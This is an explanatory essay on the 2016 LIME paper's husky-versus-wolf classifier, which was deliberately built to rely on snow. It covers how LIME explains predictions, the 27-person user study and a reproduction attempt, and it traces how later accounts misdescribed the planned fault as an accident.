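# The husky-versus-wolf snow classifier: a planned demonstration retold as an accident

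## Shortcuts in image classifiers, and the method built to expose them

The husky-versus-wolf snow classifier is a small image-recognition program from 2016 that labels a photo "wolf" if it shows snow and "husky" if it does not. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), then at the University of Washington, describe it in *Why Should I Trust You?* They deliberately gave it this fault, of a kind that ordinary testing can miss. They had a new method for explaining the output of classifiers, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and wanted to see whether people who looked at its explanations would notice that something was wrong. Many later accounts leave out this purpose, and some present the reliance on snow as an accident that surprised the researchers, which affects what the example is evidence for.

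### What a held-out test measures

An image classifier takes a photo's pixel values and returns a score for each label, say 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky". Developers train it on photos that people have already labelled, called the training set. A training algorithm repeatedly runs these photos through the classifier, compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the classifier's internal weights to reduce the errors. The procedure includes no definition of a wolf, so using any pattern in the pixels that separates the two groups will reduce the errors.

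A classifier could do well on the training photos by memorising them, so developers keep some labelled photos out of training and measure accuracy on those, which is called a held-out test. Usually they shuffle one collection and split it at random, so the training and test photos come from the same source. Competitions and leaderboards throughout machine learning use such splits. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the rankings of models on the popular image benchmarks carried over well from one dataset to another, but the accuracy figures did not.

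A held-out test measures how often the classifier will be right on more photos of the same kind. Suppose 95 percent of the wolf photos in a collection show snow, and 5 percent of the husky photos do. A rule that labels every snowy photo a wolf and every other photo a husky gets 95 percent of the training photos right. It also gets about 95 percent of the held-out photos right, because the random split gave both sets the same imbalance. On photos where the two animals are equally numerous and snow is equally common behind both, the same rule is right half the time.

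As a toy example of the problem, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No test on pictures from the same source could have distinguished these rules.

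### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and two kinds of fault

In the star-and-moon pictures, position is spuriously correlated with the label. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in the situations where people will use the classifier. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and scores well on data like the training data.

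Statisticians use "spurious" a little differently, for any correlation that is not causal. This definition fits machine learning awkwardly, because someone who wants to use a classifier worries about correlations that stop holding. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tides, which correlate with the amount of light at night because the phase of the moon affects both. Changing the tide would not change the light, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable and a prediction based on it would keep working.

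*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such links to two sources. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A model tends to rely on either kind when the spurious feature is easier to learn or less noisy than the intended one.

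Most such flaws are unplanned faults, which a model acquires in ordinary training without anyone intending them. Researchers also put flaws into models on purpose, called planted faults, so that they know the right answer when they test a method for finding flaws. The snow classifier's reliance on snow is a planted fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues also had an example of an unplanned shortcut. They trained a text classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. It scored 94.0 percent on held-out posts, but much of that accuracy came from irrelevant words in the message headers. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On a fresh set of web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier scored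 57.3 percent, not far above chance. The researchers then removed many of the misleading words by hand and retrained the classifier. Held-out accuracy fell to 88.6 percent while accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0 percent, so a developer who went by the held-out score would have picked the worse classifier.

Classifiers still learn shortcuts from bigger and more varied datasets, and people can't always spot the cues. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to identify which of three huge web image collections a picture came from. The networks were right on 84.7 percent of held-out pictures, while twenty human experts averaged 45.4 percent and guessing would give 33. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, repeated the exercise and got 84 to 87 percent. They traced much of this success to faint marks that software leaves when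 it resizes images of different original sizes to a common format. Networks given only these marks, with the picture subtracted, scored 88 to 89 percent, better than networks trained on the pictures. The high held-out score was therefore almost no help in learning how the collections differ in content.

### How LIME explains one prediction

If accuracy cannot reveal which rule a classifier follows, one can change the input and see how the output changes. LIME does this. "Model-agnostic" in its name means that it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. "Local" means that the explanation describes the classifier's behaviour only near a single input, and "interpretable" means that it uses units a person can understand, such as words or patches of a picture. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and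 colleagues, 2025).

The procedure for a photo is as follows, with the default settings that *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports for the published software.

1. Divide the photo into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. There may be about 100 of them.
2. Make many altered copies of the photo, each with a random subset of the patches greyed out. The software makes 1,000 copies and in effect tosses a coin for every patch.
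3. Run each copy through the classifier and record the score for the label in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that copies with few missing patches count most.
5. Fit a sparse linear model to the results, that is, a weighted sum with few terms that predicts the score from which patches are visible.
6. Highlight the patches with the largest positive weights, usually five, and hide the rest.

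O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction that the method's creators wrote for general readers, applies these steps to a photo that a Google network had labelled "tree frog". The remaining patches showed mainly the frog's face.

Formally, the explanation of the prediction for a photo $x$ is the simple model that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

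where

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $f$ is the classifier, and $f(z)$ is its score for the chosen label on an altered copy $z$.
- $z'$ describes the same copy as a row of ones and zeros, one per patch: 1 for visible, 0 for grey.
- $g$ is a candidate explanation from the family $G$ of linear models, with $g(z') = w \cdot z'$. Each entry of $w$ is the weight of one patch.
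- $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ is the closeness weight. $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight fades as the distance grows.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared loss: the total squared gap between the classifier's scores and the simple model's predictions, with nearby copies counting more.
- $\Omega(g)$ is the complexity penalty. It is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ patches and infinite if it uses more, so $K$ acts as a hard cap on the length of the explanation.

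Finding the best set of $K$ patches would take too long, so LIME approximates it by first choosing $K$ patches with Lasso, a standard selection technique, and then fitting their weights by least squares.

### An example with three patches

In this invented example, a photo has only three patches: the animal's head, its body and the snow behind it. The classifier's wolf score is 0.10, plus 0.75 if the snow is visible and 0.05 if the head is visible. LIME has no access to this rule and uses only the scores for the altered copies, of which three patches give eight. The last column gives the closeness weights from the software's default formula.

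| Head | Body | Snow | Wolf score | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| off | on | on | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| on | off | on | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| on | on | off | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| off | off | on | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| off | on | off | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| on | off | off | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| off | off | off | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

Four pairs of rows differ only in the snow, and the score changes by 0.75 in each. In the four pairs that differ only in the head, it changes by 0.05. Hiding the body never changes the score. A linear model with weights of 0.75 for snow, 0.05 for head and 0 for body, plus a constant of 0.10, therefore reproduces all eight scores. (The formula in the 2016 paper has no constant term, but the software fits one.) Only this model has zero loss, so the closeness weights make no difference here. With a cap of $K = 1$, the fit keeps only snow, with a weight of about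 0.74. Either way, LIME would highlight the snow, showing a viewer that the animal contributed almost nothing to a "wolf" score of 0.90.

The same arithmetic can work on a real classifier. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by the method's developers, describes a newsgroup message that a classifier assigned to atheism with a probability of 0.57. The explanation gave weights of 0.14 and 0.12 to the header words "Host" and "NNTP". Deleting both words brought the probability close to 0.31, the result of subtracting the two weights from 0.57.

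The invented case is easy because the classifier's score is a sum. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of its explanations of the parts, apart from sampling noise and a small technical error. Patches that matter only in combination are harder to explain. They found that when a detector responds only if all $p$ patches of some shape are visible, LIME gives each patch a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With two patches, each gets about one half, the same as for a classifier that adds half a point for each patch separately, so the highlighted picture would look the same for both classifiers.

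They also found that LIME can assign almost no weight to a patch that the classifier relies on heavily. By default, the software hides a patch by filling it with its own average colour rather than grey, and the problem can arise when that average looks much like the original. This seems likely with a smooth stretch of snow, whose average colour is nearly white. Users can choose a fixed fill colour instead.

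### From a highlighted patch to a judgement

A LIME explanation covers one prediction. Snow may determine the score for one photo and have no effect on the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that a single explanation is not enough to assess a whole model. They proposed a procedure for choosing a small, varied set of explanations to show a user, but they developed it for text and left the choice of images to future research. Repeated runs on the same input can also give different results, and Knab and colleagues list this instability among LIME's known weaknesses. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in a study of biological images, the highlighted areas varied strongly with the method used to divide the image. The default method agreed least with the areas a human had marked as relevant.

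Even when an explanation is faithful and stable, a person still has to judge whether the highlighted features are a good basis for the label. In one example from the 2016 paper, a Google network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. The researchers took this as a reason to trust the network more, because confusing the two guitars by their fretboards is a reasonable mistake. An explanation that highlights snow for the label "wolf" takes the same form, and it counts against the classifier only if the viewer knows that huskies also stand in snow and wants the label to depend on the animal.

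Ribeiro and colleagues tested some of LIME's merits without human subjects. They trained text classifiers that used at most ten features for any one document, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 percent of those features on average. They also simulated users. In one such test, they added ten artificial features that tracked the label in the training and validation data but not in the final test data. A program then chose between two classifiers by distrusting every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations. But the researchers had programmed it to recognise those features as bad reasons, so the test could not show whether a person who saw the highlighted patch would recognise it as a bad reason and trust the classifier less. To find that out, they needed human subjects and a classifier whose fault they already knew.

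## How the snow classifier was built and what 27 people made of it

Ribeiro and colleagues built the classifier from 20 photos and a network that Google had already trained. They picked the photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, to imitate an accident of data collection. They wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally."

The accident they had in mind came from a story that machine-learning lecturers like to tell. A contractor's program seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks, but it had only learned to recognise the time of day, because the photos with tanks were taken at one time and those without at another. Ribeiro told the story in an August 2016 interview, Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, and said he did not know how true it was. He described the husky experiment as an attempt to replicate it with dogs and wolves.

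### A linear rule on top of early features

The researchers ran each photo through Inception, Google's network, and gave the snow classifier the output of the first max-pooling layer instead of raw pixels. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes the version of Inception they cite, which has 22 layers of trained weights. The snow classifier used only the first of these layers and the pooling step after it. The full network won the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photos into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples.

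In this part of the network, 64 small filters slide across a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. Each filter computes how well a patch of 7 by 7 pixels matches some simple pattern. Max-pooling then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood of 3 by 3 results. What comes out is a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 64 numbers at each, or 200,704 numbers per photo. Each of these numbers depends on a window 11 pixels wide, about a twentieth of the width of the photo. (The exact count depends on the version of the network. In a later one, Inception v3, the first few layers produce a few million numbers.)

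The researchers trained only the last step, a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{wolf}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of 200,704 numbers for a photo, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The classifier labels the photo "wolf" if $w \cdot h + b$ is positive. In the interview, Ribeiro spoke loosely of having trained the neural network to detect snow, but the network's own weights were unchanged from Google's version.

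### Why the snow won out over the animal

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later described the first five layers of this network filter by filter. It classes most of the first layer's filters as either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. Detectors for lines and tiny curves appear in the third layer, and detectors for small circles and eyes in the fourth. The fifth layer has crude head detectors and some for the way fur parts. The snow classifier used none of these later layers, so it had no ready-made feature for an ear, a muzzle or a coat.

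Snow, however, is easy to detect with such filters. A smooth white area has few edges and little colour, while grass, leaves or gravel would activate many of them. The classifier may therefore have responded to the blankness of the snow as much as to its brightness.

The position of the snow also matters, because the logistic regression has a separate weight for every filter at every point of the grid. A wolf's ear is in a different place in each photo, so a weight that picks it up in one photo doesn't help in the next. Snow lies on the ground, which is at the bottom of nearly every picture. If snow fills the lower third of a photo, it covers about 1,000 of the 3,136 grid positions and affects about 67,000 of the 200,704 numbers, in much the same way in every wolf photo.

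The output of the early layers still contains the outline of the animal, since the later layers compute everything they detect from it, but a linear rule can hardly get at it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to the output of each successive block of layers in ResNet-50, another network trained on ImageNet, and tested how well it could name the object in the photo. With the output of the first block, it got 94 percent of the validation photos wrong, and with the output of the last block 31 percent. (Guessing among 1,000 categories gets 99.9 percent wrong.) Telling two animals apart is easier than telling a thousand things apart, but Ribeiro and colleagues gave their classifier only 20 photos to learn from.

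With so few photos and so many weights, an enormous number of rules would classify every training photo correctly, including rules based on ears and rules based on no recognisable cue. Alain and Bengio warn that a linear classifier with too many features can fit even random labels. Which rule the classifier learns then depends on the training algorithm. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and Ribeiro and colleagues used this version elsewhere in their paper. The penalty favours cues spread over many features, as a short calculation shows.

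Suppose that a cue changes $m$ of the numbers by an amount $\delta$ each, and that the classifier needs a total difference of $G$ between wolves and huskies. It can get there by giving each of the $m$ numbers a weight of $G/(m\delta)$. The sum of the squared weights is then

$$m \left(\frac{G}{m\delta}\right)^2 = \frac{G^2}{m\,\delta^2},$$

which shrinks as $m$ grows. A cue that affects 67,000 numbers costs a thousandth as much as an equally strong one that affects 67. The figure of 67 is invented, but any consistent difference between the faces of wolves and huskies would cover a far smaller part of the grid than the snow does.

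So the hand-picked photos were only part of the design. A classifier trained on the same 20 photos, but with features from one of Inception's last layers, might have relied more on the animals. Ribeiro and colleagues did not explain why they chose an early layer, but it suited a classifier that was meant to fail.

### Sixty more photos

The researchers then tried the classifier on 60 other images. They report that it predicted "wolf" if there was snow "or light background at the bottom", and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. They don't say how many of the 60 predictions fitted this pattern, though the wording suggests that all or nearly all did. "Snow" is a slight simplification, since light backgrounds had the same effect, and a husky on pale sand might well have been classified as a wolf too.

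"Why Should I Trust You?" gives no accuracy figure for the snow classifier, and one would have reflected little besides the choice of photos. The paper's newsgroup classifier is an example of a model that tests well despite having learned a bad rule, but the snow classifier is not, because it has no reported held-out score.

### The test

Each subject first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. The researchers called this set balanced, which presumably means it had five wolves and five huskies. Eight predictions were correct, and the researchers included two mistakes on purpose.

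| Photo | Number shown | Prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 4 | Wolf | Yes |
| Wolf without snow | 1 | Husky | No |
| Husky in snow | 1 | Wolf | No |
| Husky without snow | 4 | Husky | Yes |

The subjects then answered three questions: whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Next, they saw the same ten photos with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. The only explanation printed in the paper is for the husky that the classifier mistook for a wolf, and the visible part of the photo is mostly snow.

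Three independent evaluators read the written answers to count how many subjects had found the fault. They judged whether each subject had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using, and the majority decided each case.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

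Before seeing the explanations, all the subjects who mentioned snow also speculated about other patterns. Ribeiro recalled in the interview that people suggested something in the wolf's eyes or the husky's nose. According to the paper, after seeing the explanations the subjects were much more certain that snow determined the classifier's predictions.

The researchers wanted subjects who already knew about spurious correlations. The final version of the paper describes the 27 as graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, but the first version, posted online in February 2016, describes them as students and professors. Ribeiro and colleagues did not explain the change, which leaves some doubt about who the subjects were. Professors might be quicker than students to suspect the background. Either way, we can learn little from the result about people without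 such training.

### What else could have changed their answers

The 12 people who mentioned snow before seeing any explanation could have worked out the rule by comparing the classifier's two mistakes. Snow matches all ten predictions in the table above, while the animal matches only eight. These subjects also knew from their courses what to look for.

This makes the second round hard to interpret. By then the subjects had already looked at the photos and thought about how the classifier worked, and repeating the questions hinted that their first answers might need revising. Some of the 15 who had missed the snow might have noticed it on a second look without LIME's explanations. A control group that saw the photos twice, either without explanations or with randomly chosen patches highlighted, could have shown how many, but Ribeiro and colleagues had none. One of their newsgroup experiments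 did include comparisons, with 100 people in each condition and a rival explanation method as a baseline.

I would be surprised if a second look alone had taken the count from 12 to 25, though.

An explanation that greys out nearly everything except the snow almost gives away the answer to the third question. The jump therefore mainly shows that LIME highlighted the right patches and that people recognised them as snow. Either could have failed, for instance if the highlighted patches had been scattered or had covered half the animal.

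The fall in trust is weaker evidence, because every subject judged a bad classifier and distrust was always the right answer. Someone who becomes suspicious of any classifier after seeing its explanations would also have answered correctly. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to show some subjects a sound classifier, one that relied on the animals, and check that they still trusted it after seeing its explanations. Ribeiro acknowledged this limit in the interview with Data Skeptic. The team had set up models they knew were untrustworthy and watched whether people noticed. He said he would not know how to measure whether people trust a model that deserves it, except by having them use it or pay for it.

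Seventeen of the 27 subjects also distrusted the classifier from the start, so trust could not fall much further. They may have distrusted it because of the two mistakes, or because ten photos were too few to judge by. The "before" figures depend on the choice of photos as much as on the subjects. If the researchers had shown only photos that fitted the training pattern, all ten predictions would have been correct. More subjects would probably have trusted the classifier, and fewer would have thought of the snow.

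The scoring of the written answers was lenient. A subject who listed snow among several guesses counted the same as one who was sure of it, so fewer than 12 people may have worked out the fault before they saw the explanations. The paper also doesn't report whether the evaluators knew which round each answer came from.

Noticing the snow did not always lead to distrust. In the second round, 25 of the 27 people mentioned the snow, but three of the 27 still trusted the classifier, so at least one person must have mentioned the snow and trusted the classifier anyway. The reason is not recorded.

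### Could the changes be chance?

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and reported no significance test. The calculation below uses only their published totals and is not theirs.

Since the same people answered twice, a suitable test is McNemar's, which sets aside everyone who gave the same answer both times and looks only at those who switched. If nothing between the two rounds pushed people in a particular direction, a switch from trust to distrust would be as likely as the reverse, like heads and tails. The p-value is the probability that fair coins would fall at least as unevenly as the switches did. If $b$ people switched in the more common direction and $c$ in the other, with $n = b + c$, it is

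$$p = \frac{2}{2^n} \sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{n}{i}.$$

The researchers did not publish the individual answers, so $b$ and $c$ are unknown, but the totals limit their possible values. The number of people who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, so seven more people lost trust than gained it. Since only ten trusted it at first, between seven and ten people lost trust and between zero and three gained it. In the simplest case, seven people switched, all in the same direction. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, the probability of this would be 2/128, or about 0.016. By the same reasoning, between 13 and 15 people added a mention of snow and at most two dropped it.

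| Answer | Switched in the main direction | Switched the other way | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7 lost it | 0 gained it | 0.016 |
| Trust | 8 lost it | 1 gained it | 0.039 |
| Trust | 9 lost it | 2 gained it | 0.065 |
| Trust | 10 lost it | 3 gained it | 0.092 |
| Snow | 13 added it | 0 dropped it | 0.0002 |
| Snow | 14 added it | 1 dropped it | 0.001 |
| Snow | 15 added it | 2 dropped it | 0.002 |

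In all of these cases, chance is a poor explanation for the rise in mentions of snow. The fall in trust meets the customary 0.05 threshold only if at most one person gained trust after seeing the explanations. That seems likely, since it is hard to see why a picture of highlighted snow would make anyone trust the classifier more, but it can't be confirmed from the totals.

A low p-value would not show that LIME caused the change, either. The test would give the same result if people had changed their answers because they looked at the photos for longer, or because the repeated questions made them doubt themselves.

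### An attempt to rebuild it in Utrecht

In a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) tried to reproduce the experiment without the original photos or settings. Van Busschbach collected 15 photos of wolves and 15 of huskies from Google Images. Every wolf photo had snow in its lower half, and no husky photo did. Ten photos of each animal were used for training and five for testing.

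The thesis departs from the original in one important respect. Van Busschbach left out the Inception network and trained the logistic regression directly on the colour values of the pixels, 49,152 numbers for a photo of 128 by 128. This makes it a test of the same idea with even simpler features. (The thesis also describes the original features as coming from the network's first "soft-max" layer. The LIME paper has max-pooling, which is a different operation.)

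The rebuilt classifier got seven of the ten test photos right, mistaking two huskies for wolves and one wolf for a husky. That is a weak result, since coin-flipping does at least that well about 17 percent of the time. The test photos also had the same bias as the training photos, so a classifier that relied only on snow would have got all ten right. Van Busschbach suggested that the misclassified wolf photo had too little white at the bottom and that the two husky photos had enough white in the wrong places. On this account, the classifier had learned where white pixels tended to be in the training photos, which is a cruder rule than the one Ribeiro and colleagues describe.

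Van Busschbach then generated LIME explanations for three photos:

- For a wolf in snow, classified as a wolf, the highlighted patches were mostly snow in the lower half, plus the wolf's brown leg. Most of the wolf photos had some part of a brown wolf in that same spot.
- For a husky in snow, classified as a wolf, the patches were again mostly snow, but one was at the upper left. Some of the training wolves had snow all around them.
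- For a husky without snow, classified as a husky, LIME highlighted nothing at all. Every patch had a weight of zero, and other husky photos gave similar results.

The explanation was blank because LIME can grey out patches but cannot add snow. The classifier labelled every altered copy of the husky photo "husky", so there was no change for LIME to explain. Van Busschbach had given LIME only the labels. Probabilities would probably have shown small differences between the copies, and the explanation would not have been empty. But whenever a classifier predicts "husky" because there is no snow, there is no patch of missing snow to highlight. Half of the predictions in the 27-person test were of this kind, and Ribeiro and colleagues printed an explanation only for a "wolf" prediction.

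The explanations also changed somewhat when van Busschbach repeated the procedure with a different random seed, used fewer altered copies or filled the hidden patches with black instead of grey, but the highlighted area stayed similar enough for the snow to remain recognisable. Van Busschbach concluded that the results matched the original and that LIME had exposed the bias, but that LIME was too unstable to find subtler biases or to be relied on where the consequences are serious.

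The thesis supports the claim that a linear classifier trained on 20 such photos will pick up on white areas, and that LIME can highlight them. It had no human subjects, so it doesn't show whether people would notice. Only Van Busschbach, who had chosen the photos and knew what the fault was, judged the explanations.

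## How later accounts turned a planned fault into an accident

Ribeiro gave one of the first retellings himself, and he described the fault as planned. Data Skeptic (2016) released its interview with him on 19 August, the month in which the paper appeared. In the transcript, one of his answers describes three groups of people. The developers of the tank program were fooled, and Ribeiro supposed that they had "invented all kinds of explanations" for its success. The people who looked at the husky and wolf photos also didn't know what the classifier was using, and guessed at eyes and noses. Ribeiro's own team knew, because they had trained the classifier to detect snow. Several later accounts combine the three groups into one and describe the researchers as the people who were fooled.

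This report sorts retellings into three groups. Planned versions make it clear that the researchers planned the fault. Silent versions mention only that a classifier relied on snow, without explaining why. Accident versions add that the researchers were surprised by this or did not know about it.

### Talks and posts, 2016 to 2018

In November 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME at a workshop on fairness in machine learning. One of their slides has a chart of the 27 subjects' answers under the heading "Did ML experts notice it?" To ask this, the presenters must have known about the fault beforehand, so an attentive listener could have worked out that it was planned, although they never stated this on the slides. They also called the subjects experts in the heading, but the subjects were graduate students according to the final paper.

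By the next summer, at least one account no longer mentioned that the fault was planned. On 9 June 2017, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk wrote that a neural network had learned that wolves stand on snow and dogs on grass, and commented, "Obviously, the network learned incorrectly." The pseudonymous essayist Gwern included the passage in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects versions of the tank story. Gwern quoted the LIME paper, in which the researchers say they trained a bad classifier intentionally, and concluded that Nikolaychuk seemed to have misremembered. Gwern also joked that in another 25 years students might hear about ecologists who once trained a network to count wolves.

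Gwern was right about the source, but Nikolaychuk's lapse was mild. Nobody in the quoted passage is surprised, so it is a silent version. The word "incorrectly" is misleading because the classifier learned what its makers wanted it to learn. The passage also adds grass, while Ribeiro and colleagues report only that the husky photos had no snow in the background.

Singh, who had moved to the University of California, Irvine, spoke there on 12 July 2017 at a meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery. UCI Applied Innovation published an account of the talk the following month; UCI's *Husky or wolf?*, a short notice linking to it, is dated 24 August. The account's unnamed writer quotes Singh's remark that researchers "can easily be misled" because they lack insight into their models. The writer goes straight on to report that one of Singh's students made a wolf/dog classifier in a few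 hours "that seemed to work—at first", and that Singh then showed it had only learned to recognise snow. A reader would naturally conclude that the student had been misled.

The student was presumably Ribeiro, who was at the University of Washington and had helped pick the photos so that the classifier would fail. The paper does not report how long the classifier took to build, though a few hours is plausible for a logistic regression trained on 20 photos. The writer then describes tests of LIME on crowd workers but leaves out the 27 people the researchers had made the classifier for.

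Singh may have mentioned the plan aloud. *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of his slides posted on a course page in spring 2018, uses the same story about adopting a dog and the same questions about trust, so the Irvine audience probably saw something close to it. The slides first show the classifier's answers with the comment "Only 1 mistake!" After slides about a different program, the comment changes to "We've built a snow detector…" The researchers' questions to their subjects and a chart headed "Did they notice it?" appear much later.

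Read on their own, Singh's slides make the snow sound like a discovery. "We've built a snow detector" is literally true, but most audiences would take it as a joke about an accident. The slides also show a different number of mistakes than the experiment did. Subjects in the experiment saw two mistakes among ten predictions, and the slides may use a smaller selection of photos.

The first account to state outright that the researchers did not know about the fault is a TEDxDirigo talk by Peter Haas, who worked in robotics at Brown University. The talk dates from about late 2017, since Haas mentioned that the International Organization for Standardization had just formed a committee on AI. According to the transcript on Amara, a site for video captions, he showed the husky from the LIME paper and said the researchers wanted to know why an algorithm had taken it for a wolf. He asked the audience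 to guess what the algorithm had looked at, suggested the eyes, ears and snout, and then revealed that it was the snow. He found it scary that "the researchers had no idea this was happening" until they rewrote the algorithm to explain itself.

Haas's account has the events backwards. The researchers included that husky among the ten photos because the classifier got it wrong, so they had no puzzling mistake to investigate. They also didn't need to rewrite anything, because LIME uses only the classifier's outputs and leaves the classifier unchanged. Haas also said that most of the wolf photos had snow, when all of them did.

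His argument relies partly on this ignorance. He immediately added that even developers "have no idea what it's doing", and then turned to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Towards the end of the talk, however, he cited the dog-and-wolf program as a model of transparency, because people could check its explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had set out to test something close to that.

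In October 2018, Boozarjomehri wrote about the example in *Is this a wolf?*, a post for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. Boozarjomehri imagined an algorithm that labels a photo of a corgi "dog" because of "the snow and lack of trees" behind it, and attributed this example of a classifier "focusing on unintended features" to the research that produced LIME. The LIME paper doesn't mention a corgi or missing trees, and its classifier treated snow as evidence for "wolf". The word "unintended" is ambiguous, because someone who wanted a working wolf detector would not intend it to use snow, but the people who built this one did. Boozarjomehri therefore leaves open whether the fault was planned, though the wording leans towards accident.

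### How the classifier acquired a good test score

From about 2019, the example became common in textbooks, lectures and the introductions of research papers. Most of these accounts omit the fact that the fault was planned, and several add that the classifier did well on test data.

Renkl's *Introduction*, the first chapter of a student booklet from LMU Munich, presents the husky-versus-wolf classifier as an example of an algorithm that does well on a test set but badly in the real world. In this account, nobody knows why the program mistakes some huskies for wolves until an explanation method shows that it is relying on the snow. Renkl cites works up to 2019. Renkl's supervisor was Christoph Molnar, whose textbook makes a similar claim about test performance.

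Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021) describe the example in one sentence of *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*. They write that "the trained network" used snow to separate the wolf and husky classes "present in the dataset", and they list this among the limitations that researchers must address before such systems are widely used. The original researchers had assembled the dataset for the demonstration and used Google's network weights unchanged, but a reader of this account would picture an ordinary dataset and a network trained on it.

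Ayyar and colleagues also call the classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. The comparison suggests an accident, because the horse's owner was fooled too.

Later authors who refer to a neural network are following the LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues write that their subjects speculated about what "the neural network was picking up on".

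One of the paper's authors also uses the example to make a point about test accuracy. In *AI Ethics*, a set of lecture slides for Stanford's machine-learning course, Guestrin (2022) asks "Isn't test accuracy enough?" and answers with the huskies and wolves, concluding that test accuracy may miss critical issues such as bad data. Guestrin introduces the example as a user study and later shows the chart of the 27 subjects, so students could tell that the researchers had been testing people. But the slides do not state that the researchers planned the fault, and the paper reports no test accuracy for this classifier. The newsgroup classifier, which does fit the argument, appears later in the same lecture.

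In October 2022, Risser, Picard and colleagues credited the classifier with "reasonable accuracy" in *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases*. The closest the LIME paper comes to an accuracy figure is that eight of the ten predictions shown to subjects were correct, and the researchers had chosen those ten. Risser and colleagues warn that developers may not notice such behaviour until people are using the product, and they give the snow classifier as a typical case of "undesired algorithmic bias". Later they use it to illustrate data collection that ends up "inadvertently encouraging models to learn biased decisions". The LIME researchers had introduced the bias on purpose. The survey doesn't describe scientists being baffled by the result, but the words "undesired" and "inadvertently" still present the planned fault as an accident.

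Molnar makes the most definite claim. The *Introduction* to his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which cites a 2023 survey, lists the snow classifier with two models whose faults were unplanned. One is a whale detector that relied on artefacts in audio files, and the other is an image classifier that used text printed on the pictures. Molnar writes that in all three examples "the flaws didn't lower the predictive performance on the test set."

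No published score for the snow classifier supports this claim. It might be true for test photos with the same bias as the training photos, although van Busschbach's rebuilt version did poorly even on those.

Delzer and Bender wrote in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) that spurious correlations are common across popular datasets and tasks. As "popular examples" they gave a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo and one that recognised wolves by snow. The horse example supports their statement because nobody had arranged the copyright tag for the classifier to find, but the wolf example does not, because its 20 photos were chosen to contain a spurious correlation.

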